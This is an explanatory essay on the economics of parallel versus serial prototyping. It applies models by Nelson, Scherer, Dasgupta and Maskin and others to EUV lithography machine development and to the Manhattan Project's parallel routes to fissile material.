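# Parallel prototyping in tool development: how far money can replace successive rounds of building and testing

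## What parallel prototyping is and what a lithography machine consists of

Parallel prototyping means building several versions of a new product at the same time, testing them, and keeping the one that works best. The usual alternative is serial iteration, in which a team builds one version, tests it, and uses what it learned to design the next. Economists have studied the choice between the two since the early 1960s, at first for military aircraft and missiles. Parallel prototyping is expensive for makers of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, because a single machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

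A toolmaker might expect to need five prototypes, at two years each, before it has a machine it can sell. Developing them one after another would take ten years. If the company could afford to build all five at once, would it finish in two years?

How much time a company saves by building five prototypes at once depends on what the prototypes are. Suppose the engineers can already draw all five designs and know that one of them is right, but don't know which. Building all five at once identifies the right one in two years. A team building them one at a time would stop at its first success, so it would take ten years only if the right design came last. The company therefore saves at most eight years. If the five designs are equally likely to be right, the team building one at a time needs three prototypes on average, or six years, so the expected saving is four years.

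If each prototype corrects the faults found in the previous one, nobody can design the fifth at the start, so five times the budget buys five variants of the first.

### Four ways to buy time

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, lists three ways to finish a development project sooner at a higher cost: assign more talent to it, start later steps before the earlier ones have yielded all their information, or pursue several approaches at once. It helps to split the last of these according to whether the approaches are whole machines or only parts of one, which makes four:

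- More people on one task. A company doubles the team that writes the control software for a machine's moving parts.
- Overlapping stages. A company orders the factory tooling for a machine while the prototype is still on the test stand.
- Parallel branches for a whole system. The US military paid for two competing full-scale prototypes on the way to the F-22 fighter, and did so again for the F-35.
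- Parallel branches for one subsystem. The American atomic bomb programme started with five methods of producing fissile material, at an estimated $100 million each, and took four of them into production.

Each approach has a drawback. Adding staff brings diminishing returns, as Scherer notes. When stages overlap, the team starts the later stage with information that may turn out to be wrong, and if it is, they have to redo the work. Whole-system branches multiply nearly the entire cost. Subsystem branches cost less because the team builds the rest of the machine only once, but a part that outperforms its alternatives in separate tests may still work badly when engineers combine it with the other parts.

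### Selecting and learning

Parallel and serial work differ in how designers use information as well as in timing. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, count tests as serial if designers use the findings of one to plan another, and as parallel if they follow a fixed plan regardless of the other tests' results. Parallel testing is faster, but the team cannot learn between tests and so runs more of them.

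Their model starts with the example of a door lock. An engineer has three possible shapes for the locking barrel and gives each a probability of being the best. A test shows for certain whether one shape is the best. If it isn't, its probability falls to zero and the others rise in proportion. Every test has a fixed price and a fixed waiting time, and the best plan depends on how the price of a test compares with the cost of waiting for it. Expensive tests favour working in series, because an early success lets the team skip the remaining tests, while slow tests favour working in parallel. A prototype lithography machine is both very expensive and very slow to test, so the model can't show which approach is better without figures for the cost of delay.

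A more basic limit is that the engineer in the model has the complete list of candidates before testing starts and learns from a failed test only which one to cross off. Serial testing then saves money but never produces a fourth shape for the barrel, and finding such a new option is often the goal when developing a new machine. Parallel branches can only select among ideas that exist when the branches start, whereas a team that iterates can also act on ideas that arise from a failed test.

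*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* uses simulation to compare trial-and-error learning with "selectionism", its term for running independent approaches and picking the best afterwards. It considers projects in which the team does not know some of the relevant factors at the outset. In these projects, trial-and-error learning performs better if the team cannot run its trials in a realistic user environment. The simulation also qualifies an established result from computational optimisation, that more complex problems justify more parallel trials. When some factors are unforeseeable, the best number of trials may fall as complexity rises, because each trial becomes less informative.

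De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006) explain in *Management of novel projects under conditions of high uncertainty* that when everything in a project interacts, a factor the team has overlooked can invalidate its other decisions, whereas in a simple project those decisions stay intact. A ranking of the branches then means little. They suggest that the team may have to learn more first, and run alternatives side by side only once the project is fairly stable.

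The main case is the Circored plant, which the mining company Cleveland Cliffs and the engineering firm Lurgi began to build in 1997. It used hot, pressurised hydrogen to convert iron ore into iron briquettes. Lurgi had verified this process only in a laboratory-scale prototype. The partners had drawn up detailed lists of risks and countermeasures. The first phase of the start-up, in February 1999, went well. After that, each time the team solved a problem, another appeared a little further downstream, and most of the problems were not on the lists. Each attempt at a fix took days, because the engineers had to cool the plant, clear out the explosive hydrogen, make the change and reheat the plant. The plant reached successful production in March 2001, under new project leadership.

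Five Circored plants built from one set of drawings would all have run into the same first fault. Five different designs might have included one that avoided it, but the engineers had little idea where the faults lay, so they could not have known which parts to vary. Once a fault was visible, extra plants would have let the team try several repairs at once, which would have shortened each round but left the number of rounds about the same. Circored is a single case, and De Meyer and colleagues chose it because it supports their point.

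Scherer agrees that the case for working in series is stronger when finished projects improve the prospects of later ones, but adds that simultaneous projects can also learn from each other, which strengthens the case for parallel work. That case therefore depends a good deal on whether rival teams share what they find.

### The parts of a lithography machine

ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the field, describes its lithography machines as essentially projectors. The machine projects light through a master pattern, shrinks the image, and focuses it onto a silicon wafer. It prints one copy, moves the wafer slightly, and prints the next, until copies cover the wafer and one layer is complete. ASML says a chip takes 100 or more such rounds, while Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, puts the figure for a typical device at 50 or more.

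A lithography machine starts with a light source, and shorter wavelengths print finer features. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes the move from mercury lamps at 436 and then 365 nanometres (billionths of a metre) to gas lasers at 248 and then 193 nanometres, in the deep ultraviolet (DUV) range, and then to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. To make EUV light, the machine shoots out 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 25 micrometres across. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma that gives off the light.

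Illumination optics then even out and shape the beam. In the DUV version, they include an array of 4,000 separately controllable mirrors, according to ASML's *Pushing k1 further*. The shaped light reaches the mask, also called the reticle, which carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size. DUV light passes through the mask. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror, and the beam travels in a vacuum.

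Projection optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. They consist of lenses for DUV and mirrors for EUV. If one of the EUV mirrors were the size of Germany, its tallest hill would stand a millimetre high, by the comparison in ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Each mirror still returns only about 70% of the light, so six in a row pass on roughly 12%, which is one reason why the power of the source matters so much. The optics also help to set the smallest printable feature, through a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

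smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the printing process. ASML's best DUV machines, which work through a layer of water between lens and wafer, have an aperture of 1.35. Dividing their wavelength of 193 nanometres by 1.35 gives about 143 nanometres. The newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55, and dividing their wavelength of 13.5 nanometres by 0.55 gives about 25 nanometres. For the same k₁, they therefore print features nearly six times smaller.

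The wafer and the mask both sit on moving stages. The wafer is coated with resist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it, and later steps in other equipment turn the exposed pattern into circuitry. During an exposure, the mask slides through a narrow slit of light while the wafer moves the opposite way. Because the pattern on the mask is larger than its image on the wafer, the mask must travel farther and faster. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 15 g for the mask and 5 g for the wafer, with the two motions synchronised to the nanometre. The machine has two wafer stages, so its sensors can measure one wafer while it exposes another.

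VerWey (2024) reports in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that an EUV machine contains about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers and weighs some 180 tonnes. ASML reportedly builds only 15% of the machine itself. The German firm Zeiss, for example, makes the mirrors. A machine reportedly cost $350 million in 2023, so five would cost $1.75 billion at that price, excluding design costs.

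The subsystems depend on each other, which limits what can be learned by prototyping them in separate branches, even though having so many suppliers makes this seem a natural way to save money. Gerard van Engelen, an ASML engineer, explained in Control Design's *Taking Control to the Extreme* that the control system passes an error in the wafer stage forward to the mask stage, which can correct it. Testing the wafer stage alone therefore leaves out part of what makes the finished machine accurate.

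### Throughput, overlay and uptime

Throughput is the number of wafers a machine prints in an hour. Overlay is how accurately it lines up each layer with the layers beneath. Uptime is the share of time the machine is in working order.

Overlay is how accurately each layer of a chip lines up with the layers below it. *Overlay Measurement* explains that if the hole for an electrical contact misses the metal below, the connection has high resistance or is missing entirely. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the tolerance is typically 30% of the feature size, which is a few nanometres on leading chips. A single layer outside that tolerance can ruin a chip even after dozens of layers have been made correctly.

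A chipmaker earns money on working chips, and their number is roughly proportional to wafers per hour, times hours of operation, times the fraction of chips that work. A machine that prints 220 wafers an hour but stands idle half the time produces no more than one that prints 110 and never stops. Repair time therefore matters too. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TWINSCAN Machine Uptime* reports that the modular design of the NXE:3400C cut the time needed to replace a defective mirror from 48 hours to between eight and ten. At that model's peak rate of 175 wafers an hour, a 48-hour stop means 8,400 lost exposures, and a ten-hour stop means 1,750.

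Improving one of the three can also make another worse. Engineers could improve overlay by measuring more alignment marks on each wafer, but according to MathWorks' *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning*, the measuring must take no longer than the exposure of the previous wafer. Stronger light prints faster, but it heats the optics and distorts the image. A prototype that does well only on speed therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

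ASML has improved speed and overlay together through serial iteration, one model after another. Raaijmakers reports in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* that between 2010 and about 2019 the company's immersion machines went from 175 to 275 wafers an hour while the overlay error fell from 3 nanometres to 1.4. The next model reached 295 wafers an hour and 1 nanometre. We can't tell from these figures alone whether a richer company would have made these improvements sooner by working on several designs at once.

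The sides of an alignment mark should be vertical, but variations in chip production sometimes leave them tilted, and then each colour of light in the sensor gives a different position for the wafer. In the same years, ASML's engineers learned that marks deform, but only through working with customers, as Simon Mathijssen, who worked on the problem, recalls in *Aligning lithography to the nanometer* (van den Hurk, 2021). Before that, they had no reason to start a branch with a sensor designed to cope with deformed marks.

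### Why development speed matters for AI chips

Makers of the most advanced AI chips depend on EUV machines, and VerWey names ASML as the only supplier. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that ASML said in October 2026 that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. The company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. Quicker development would do little to relieve the shortage in those two years, because ASML mainly lacks factory space, parts and skilled assemblers for existing designs. Over a longer period, the speed of an AI-driven hardware expansion depends partly on how soon better machines arrive. ASML's NXE:3800E prints more than 220 wafers an hour, compared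 with 160 for its predecessor, according to van Gerven in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. The new model therefore raised each machine's hourly output by more than a third, which exceeds the 30% capacity increase that ASML had planned for 2027.

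## How many attempts to run at once

In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, published a small worked example about how many prototypes of a new fighter aircraft to build at once. In the example, the Air Force has several designs on paper and can build and fly prototypes of as many as it likes. Scherer restated the figures in 2011, and they are simple enough to check by hand.

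### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Building and flying one prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The flight tests show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Before the tests, each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. After the tests, the Air Force develops one design, choosing a good one unless all are poor.

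With a single prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. The expected time in months is 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58. With two prototypes, the probability that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The Air Force spends $10 million more on prototypes but saves an average of $12 million in later development. The expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months.

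After that, speed costs money:

| Prototypes at once | Chance that all are poor | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost of each month saved by the last prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 90.0 | 58.0 | – |
| 2 | 0.36 | 88.0 | 50.8 | none (cost falls) |
| 3 | 0.22 | 90.8 | 46.5 | $0.65 million |
| 4 | 0.13 | 96.5 | 43.9 | $2.2 million |
| 5 | 0.08 | 103.9 | 42.3 | $4.8 million |

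Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to have the aircraft a month earlier. At that price, it is worth buying three prototypes but not a fourth.

The expected time with n prototypes is 40 + (30 × 0.6ⁿ) months. Extra prototypes shrink only the second term, so the expected time always stays above 40 months. Even the best design needs 20 months of prototype work and then 20 months of development. Even with unlimited money, the Air Force would therefore save at most 18 of the original 58 months, or 31%.

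The second prototype pays for itself only because prototypes are cheap in this example. If each cost $30 million, the second would add $18 million to the total and save the same 7.2 months, so each month saved would cost $2.5 million. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, listed three conditions that favour parallel work: prototypes that are cheap relative to the whole system, a large technical advance, and real doubt about which alternative is best.

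The prototype test must also be informative. This is the central issue in Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), which draws on about fifty case studies, mostly of military projects. If a developer can find out what a device will cost only by paying for its whole development, he may as well develop the one with the lower estimate. In Nelson's example, if the flight test revealed nothing, every extra prototype would be a $10 million loss.

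Klein's evidence on how much such tests reveal both supports and weakens the case for testing several designs. In all but two of the dozen American airborne radar programmes he looked at, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. A full-scale test was therefore cheap compared with what followed, which favours testing several designs. But most of the problems, above all in making the equipment reliable, came after the test, so a design that looked good at that stage could still turn out to be poor.

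### Trying prototypes in turn

Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once. He left out the serial plan of building a prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first is poor. Scherer noticed the omission in the 1960s and returned to it in 2011. With a limit of three prototypes, the serial plan costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, and takes 65.7 months.

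Building prototypes one at a time saves money because the Air Force may not need the later ones. It always pays for the first, but it needs the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.36. The expected cost is $19.6 million, compared with $30 million for three at once, and the chance of ending up with a good design is the same. Building all three at once therefore costs $10.4 million more and saves 19.2 months, or about $540,000 for each month saved. Nelson's Air Force should still build them at once because it values a month at $1 million, but a customer that values a month at less than about $540,000 should build them one at a time.

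Bad luck also causes a longer delay in the serial plan. In both plans, there is a 22% chance that all three designs are poor. If that happens, the parallel team finishes after 70 months and the serial team after 110.

### When another branch is worth its cost

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, put the problem in a more general form. A team can try many approaches to a problem, and any one success solves it. The model has five symbols:

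- N is the number of approaches, or branches.
- p is the probability that any one branch succeeds.
- q is the probability that it fails, which is 1 − p.
- M is the cost of one branch.
- B is the present value of the benefits if the project succeeds.

The branches are independent, so the probability that all N fail is q^N, and the probability that the project succeeds is 1 − q^N.

The last branch makes a difference only if the other N − 1 all fail and it succeeds. The probability of that is q^(N−1) × p. Another branch is therefore worth adding as long as

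q^(N−1) × p × B > M

Suppose a branch costs $1 billion and has a 20% chance of success. If success is worth $10 billion, the rule gives four branches. If it is worth $20 billion, the rule gives seven, and at $40 billion it gives ten. Each doubling adds only three branches because a new branch matters only if all the others fail, which becomes less likely as branches are added. A lower chance of success can also justify more branches. At $40 billion, the rule gives 14 branches instead of ten if each has a 5% chance. At 2%, even the first branch is worth only $800 million, less than it costs, so the company should not start.

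This rule says how many branches to plan but not how many to run at the same time. One of Scherer's illustrations has ten branches with a 20% chance each, which together give an 89% chance of success. His formulas yield the following costs and times for different schedules, if each branch takes one period:

| Schedule | Expected cost (in units of M) | Expected time (periods) | Cost of each period saved, compared with the row above |
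|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 | – |
| Two at a time | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Five at a time | 6.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| All ten at once | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10 |

Cutting the first few months from the schedule costs little, but cutting the last few is very expensive, for two reasons. First, larger batches can waste more attempts. When one attempt succeeds, the others in its batch are already under way, so a team can waste up to one attempt if it runs two at a time, four if it runs five, and nine if it runs all ten. Second, there is less time left to save. A team running five at a time already finishes in a single period two times out of three, so running all ten at once helps only in the remaining third of cases.

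Scherer proved that cost rises ever faster in this way whenever the team spreads its branches evenly over time, and the economist Edwin Mansfield later measured the relation in real projects. Starting with few branches and running more in later periods costs slightly less than an even spread, because an early success can make the later branches unnecessary. For 60 branches with a 5% chance each, the cheapest schedule over six periods runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 branches. It costs only 3.3% less than running ten each time, so a manager need not worry much about the exact pattern.

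Scherer also objected to Nelson's fixed price for a month of delay. A company that finishes late loses the benefits the product would have brought in during the delay, so the larger the yearly benefit, the more it should pay for speed. Scherer's 2011 calculations assume that each experiment costs $1,000, has a 1% chance of success, and could lead to benefits of $25,000 a year. A company that runs all its experiments in the first year should run 108, which gives it a 66% chance of success. If it can spread them over two years, it should plan for up to 174, because it can cancel the second batch if the first succeeds. Its chance of success rises to 83%, and it finishes after 1.4 years on average.

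Two batches were substantially more profitable than one, while a third and a fourth added little. The company in this calculation learns nothing from its failures, so the whole gain comes from the option to stop.

### When branches fail together

The formula 1 − q^N works only if the branches are independent. Two designs often share a component, a supplier or a mistaken belief about physics, so one flaw can make both fail. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two research teams whose results are more correlated when their projects are more similar.

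Suppose each of two branches has a 40% chance of success, as in Nelson's example. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If they are perfectly correlated, the second succeeds only when the first does, and the chance stays at 40%. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 52%, so the second branch adds 12 percentage points instead of 24.

A modest resemblance between the two designs is enough to change Nelson's answer. With a correlation of 0.5, two prototypes cost $94 million on average and take 54.4 months, which is $4 million more and 3.6 months less than a single prototype. Each month saved costs about $1.1 million, slightly more than Nelson's Air Force was willing to pay, so the second prototype, which would otherwise have paid for itself, isn't worth building.

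Correlation can also be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin mention problems that have only one right solution, which nobody can identify in advance. If two designs cannot both be right and each has a 40% chance, building both gives an 80% chance of success. The lock barrel and the toolmaker with five finished drawings were cases of this kind, so they make parallel work look better than it is when designs share weaknesses.

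Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively conclude that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. Customers need only one success, so they gain when one firm switches to an unusual approach that might work where the usual one fails. But switching also makes it more likely that the rival alone succeeds. The firm that switches earns nothing from that part of the benefit, so it stays closer to its rival's approach than customers would like. This result depends on the winner taking most of the reward.

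An organisation that pays for all the branches could choose different designs, but it may not. Scherer observed in 1966 that parallel projects inside one organisation tend to follow the ideas its technical leaders favour. He called the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which absorb the heat of a missile's return through the atmosphere, a glaring example. Whoever pays for several branches therefore has to check what could make them all fail, and may do better with a less promising design that would fail for different reasons. In Nelson's example, adding an independent second design with a 30% chance of success gives a 58% chance that at least one is good, compared with 52% for a second design that is as promising as the first but has a correlation of 0.5 with it.

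### Learning from failures and from other teams

Scherer's basic model also leaves out learning between trials, which only the serial plan allows. Suppose that in Nelson's example one failed prototype raises the next design's chance of being good from 0.4 to 0.6, and a second failure raises it to 0.8. Building up to three in turn then costs $70.8 million and takes 58.2 months on average, while building three at once still costs $90.8 million and takes 46.5 months. Learning cuts the time saved by parallel work from 19 months to 12 and almost doubles its extra cost. Each month saved costs $1.7 million instead of $540,000, so at Nelson's price of $1 million a month the Air Force should build its prototypes one after another.

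Scherer accepted that a moderately parallel plan might be cheaper as well as faster than a strictly serial one if the teams exchanged findings. Simultaneous projects together may also be able to afford specialised equipment that a single project could not, and rivalry may make the teams work harder. He doubted that these effects were strong enough to reverse the tradeoff in general. He thought that a finished project teaches its successor more than two unfinished projects teach each other, and he argued that rivalry motivates most when there are few competitors. He admitted that there was little evidence either way.

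Sharing also has a drawback, because teams that read each other's results start to resemble each other. Ellerman (2014) describes search under real uncertainty as a balance between climbing the hill one is on and exploring other hills. A team that hears of a rival's success has good reason to switch to the rival's approach, and then nobody explores the alternatives. If sharing raises each of two branches' chances from 40% to 50% but also raises the correlation between them from zero to 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62.5%, slightly lower than the 64% without sharing. A sponsor might therefore want teams to share test methods and measurements, which help everyone, earlier than they share design choices.

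The teams may not want to share what they know. De Meyer and colleagues imagine that a military aircraft has crashed in the jungle of Laos with a nuclear bomb on board. The commanders send out seven search parties and promise a huge reward to whichever finds it. The reward makes each party try hard, but it also gives them a reason to hide information from the others. De Meyer and colleagues recommend that parallel teams share the reward for the overall result, and that managers also judge them on how well they work.

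### Keeping the best of several results

So far, each branch has counted as either a success or a failure, but lithography machines also vary in quality, and a chipmaker will pay more for one that prints more wafers. A team that runs its branches in turn and stops at the first acceptable machine gives up the chance of a better one. Running branches in parallel can produce several successes to choose from. Scherer calculated that 50 branches, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 92% chance of producing at least one success and a 10% chance of producing five or more.

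Statisticians call the relevant quantity the expected maximum of N draws. Imagine that finished designs would print 150 wafers an hour on average, and that their speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The best of N independent designs would then have these expected speeds:

| Designs built | Expected speed of the best (wafers an hour) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150 |
| 2 | 161 |
| 5 | 173 |
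| 10 | 181 |
| 100 | 200 |

Going from one design to two adds 11 wafers an hour. Going from five to ten requires five more machines but adds fewer than eight wafers an hour. An extra design helps only if it beats the best of the others, which becomes less likely as the number of designs grows.

The gain is proportional to the spread. If the standard deviation were 40, the best of five would reach 197 wafers an hour instead of 173, even though the average design would be no better. A company that can discard all but the best should therefore prefer branches whose results are hard to predict. Correlation also reduces the gain. If the two designs have a correlation of 0.5, the better one is expected to exceed the average by 8 wafers an hour, instead of the 11 expected without correlation.

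On a bell curve, extremely good results are very rare. Profits from innovations are far more uneven. According to Scherer, the most profitable tenth of innovations brings in between 48% and 93% of the total, depending on the sample. He simulated such uneven payoffs in what he called a dartboard experiment. A computer filled a board of 100 cells with payoffs from a very uneven distribution, then threw between 5 and 100 darts at random. Every dart cost the same, and a second hit on the same cell earned nothing. He repeated this with 40 boards. The best cell was worth $58,010 on the poorest board and $1,065,124 on the richest.

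When a dart cost $4,000 or less, the most profitable number of darts was at least 100, the most Scherer tried. At $6,000 it was 50, and at $8,000 it was 20. These exact numbers are unreliable because a few lucky hits on very valuable cells change the averages a lot. At $6,000 there was a second peak at 20 darts, which Scherer attributed to luck. He was confident only that the best number is between 15 and 40 when the cost of a dart is close to what it earns on average.

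Even that range is probably too high for a toolmaker. Scherer added up the payoffs from all the cells that the darts hit, as if a company could sell every successful product. That assumption makes sense for a drug company with medicines for different diseases. But a company that needs one lithography machine for one generation of chips will sell the best design and abandon the others, so each extra attempt earns it less than it would in Scherer's dartboard model.

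The cost of each attempt explains much of the difference between industries in how many attempts they make. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon, and chose five for further experiments. Compounds are cheap to make and discard, but a prototype machine has to be designed, built and tested. Cheaper designs from AI would reduce only the design cost.

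### When the team does not know what matters

A company that picks the best of several prototypes relies on its tests to rank them correctly. If a short laboratory test has a correlation of only 0.5 with the speed a machine will reach in a factory, the expected gain from choosing among the prototypes is half what it would be with a perfect test. The machine that tested best out of five would then beat the average by about 12 wafers an hour in the factory. With a perfect test, the company could have gained roughly as much by building only two machines instead of five.

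Sommer and Loch simulated an extreme form of this problem in their 2004 paper, *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*. They represented a project as a search on a rugged landscape, where each point is a combination of design choices and its height is how well the product performs. The team moves to nearby designs that look better, and may get stuck on a low hill when there are much higher ones elsewhere. Complexity means that the choices interact, so changing one alters the effect of the others. More interactions make the landscape more rugged, with more hills to get stuck on.

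A team that learns by trial and error changes its plans, and even its targets, as it discovers unforeseen factors, while a team that relies on parallel trials runs several independent searches at once. The comparison of the two methods also included their costs.

When the team knows all the factors, more complexity justifies more parallel trials, because each trial starts from a different design and with enough of them one is likely to lead to a very good result. When the team doesn't know some of the factors and its tests are unrealistic, trial-and-error learning works better, because a team running parallel trials has to choose a design without seeing the effect of those factors. An unknown factor that affects all designs equally doesn't change their ranking, but in a complex project it may help one design and ruin another, so the team learns less from extra trials.

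The complexity levels in such a simulation describe an artificial landscape, and nobody can measure the corresponding level for a real machine. A toolmaker can still ask whether parallel branches suit its project. If its engineers can list what might go wrong, and its tests resemble conditions in a chip factory, parallel branches are reasonable to fund. If most faults in the last prototype were unexpected, it should spend more of its money on finding the next unexpected fault sooner.

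De Meyer and colleagues suggest choosing an approach based on cost. When parallel trials are cheap and repeated rounds of learning are expensive, a company should run trials side by side, as Japanese electronics firms did in the early 1990s when they put many products on the market to see which sold. When parallel trials are expensive and repeated rounds are cheap, it should keep to one project and adjust it along the way. When both are cheap, it can combine them. When both are expensive, it should plan thoroughly, leave some slack in the design and try to get the product right the first time. Their example is the Boeing 777, whose first flying prototype Boeing later sold to a customer.

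Like the Boeing 777, a complete lithography machine is expensive both to duplicate and to rebuild, which favors thorough planning. But planning works only for problems that somebody can foresee, and most of the problems at the Circored plant could not be foreseen. A toolmaker can avoid part of this dilemma by making tests cheaper. Loch and colleagues show that lower testing costs are a key benefit of modular products, whose parts engineers can develop separately. With three candidates for each of three parts, a team that can test the parts separately needs nine tests. If the parts affect each other, it may have to test all 27 combinations, each in a complete machine.

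## The Manhattan Project and the first long-range missiles

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, has been a standard example of parallel development since Nelson used it in 1959. Its largest expense was producing fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that could sustain an explosive chain reaction. In the spring of 1942 several methods looked possible, but nobody had made either material in useful quantities. The project's leaders chose to fund all the methods they took seriously.

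### Five routes and what they cost

Sources count the methods differently. Scherer gives five, of which four reached production. Gosling (2010) lists four in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history. In *James B. Conant's Interview*, a 1965 conversation published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, interviewer Stephane Groueff says there were five at first and connects the reduction to four with the heavy-water reactor. The Acquisition Talk blog post *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* counts three routes to uranium and two to plutonium.

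These accounts mostly agree if the five routes in May 1942 were gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge and electromagnetic separation for uranium, and graphite and heavy-water reactors for plutonium. Gosling treats the two kinds of reactor as one method. Thermal diffusion, another way of enriching uranium, was not among the five. A government committee had rejected it in 1940, and the project added it only in 1944. Only three of the original five routes reached full-scale production, so Scherer's four production methods must include thermal diffusion.

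Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending to the end of 1945:

| Route | What happened to it | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Full-scale plant | 512 |
| Electromagnetic separation | Full-scale plant | 478 |
| Plutonium from graphite reactors | Full-scale plant | 390 |
| Plutonium from heavy-water reactors | Heavy-water plants built as a backup | 27 |
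| Centrifuge | Cancelled in November 1942 | Not listed separately |
| Thermal diffusion | Rejected in 1940, added in 1944 | 16 |

The three full-scale routes cost $1.38 billion, compared with a May 1942 estimate of about $100 million each, or $300 million in total. Part of the difference is the cost of running the plants. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, separates operations from construction and other plant costs, which come to $1.1 billion for these three routes. In December 1942 the project's leaders expected the whole project to cost about $400 million, but it cost $1.89 billion.

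### How the favourite kept changing

If the leaders had chosen one route, their choice would have depended heavily on the month in which they made it. The following table draws on Gosling and Scherer:

| Date | Leading route or routes | Routes in trouble or out of favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Centrifuge, in the view of many scientists | Thermal diffusion, electromagnetic separation |
| July 1941 | Gaseous diffusion, in a British report | All the others |
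| December 1941 | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge | – |
| Spring 1942 | Electromagnetic separation gains ground | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge |
| May 1942 | No clear leader | – |
| Mid-November 1942 | Electromagnetic separation and plutonium | Centrifuge cancelled, gaseous diffusion given lower priority |
| Early December 1942 | Gaseous diffusion, according to a review committee | Electromagnetic separation |

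Electromagnetic separation gained favor because the physicist Ernest Lawrence converted one of his particle accelerators at Berkeley and produced enriched samples before anyone else. In the autumn of 1942 the project's scientific committee considered backing only his method, but James Conant, the chemist who chaired it, talked the other members out of it. A few weeks later, a review committee of mostly engineers from the chemical company DuPont doubted that Lawrence could produce enough uranium to matter in the war.

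Conant had explained his reasoning in a May 1942 letter to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). He thought that all five methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might make their finishing dates differ by six months or a year. Discarding some of them might therefore mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

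Conant's argument differs from Scherer's model, in which each branch either succeeds or fails. Conant expected several methods to work and wanted the one that finished first. If the fastest of five methods finishes six to twelve months before the slowest, and long delays are as likely as short ones, then the fastest finishes three to six months before a method picked at random. Four extra methods at $100 million each would therefore have cost $67 million to $133 million per month saved. Conant thought the price worth paying. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, he feared that Germany might be up to a year ahead and wrote that a three-month delay might be fatal.

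Conant also had a less technical reason. He admitted to Bush that if he did not approve everybody's project, some disappointed scientists might take their case to the public or to the country's leading physicists. Any sponsor who has to close one of several branches faces a similar problem, and may keep funding a branch that is no longer technically justified.

Some of the methods available in 1942 would have gone badly if chosen alone. Westinghouse engineers could not stop parts of their model centrifuge from failing under vibration. The electromagnetic method produced uranium for a bomb, but only with help from other plants. Plutonium alone would probably have been enough, since the bomb tested in July 1945 used it. With perfect foresight, the project's leaders could have left out the three uranium plants, which cost $1 billion, and still had a bomb that summer. But Conant was especially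 doubtful about plutonium, and the British scientists had dismissed it in 1941.

### Parallel branches without cheap tests

The leaders had meant to carry fewer methods into full production. According to Bush's (1942) *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, they had hoped in June to cut the number from four to one or two within six months. This was close to Nelson's plan of testing several designs cheaply and then developing the best one. By December they had cut the number to three and did not think it safe to go further.

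Because of the deadline, the leaders decided in November 1942 to take the three surviving methods directly to full scale without waiting for cheaper tests in pilot plants. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, ran research, plant design and construction at the same time. Soon after his appointment, he had asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, and they said they might be wrong by a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

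The Manhattan Project combined parallel branches with extreme overlap, which makes it hard to tell how much time each saved. The overlap also caused trouble when the plants began trial runs, which Gosling describes as a period of intermittent shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. It also meant that the government had to pay for a factory, rather than a prototype, for each surviving branch.

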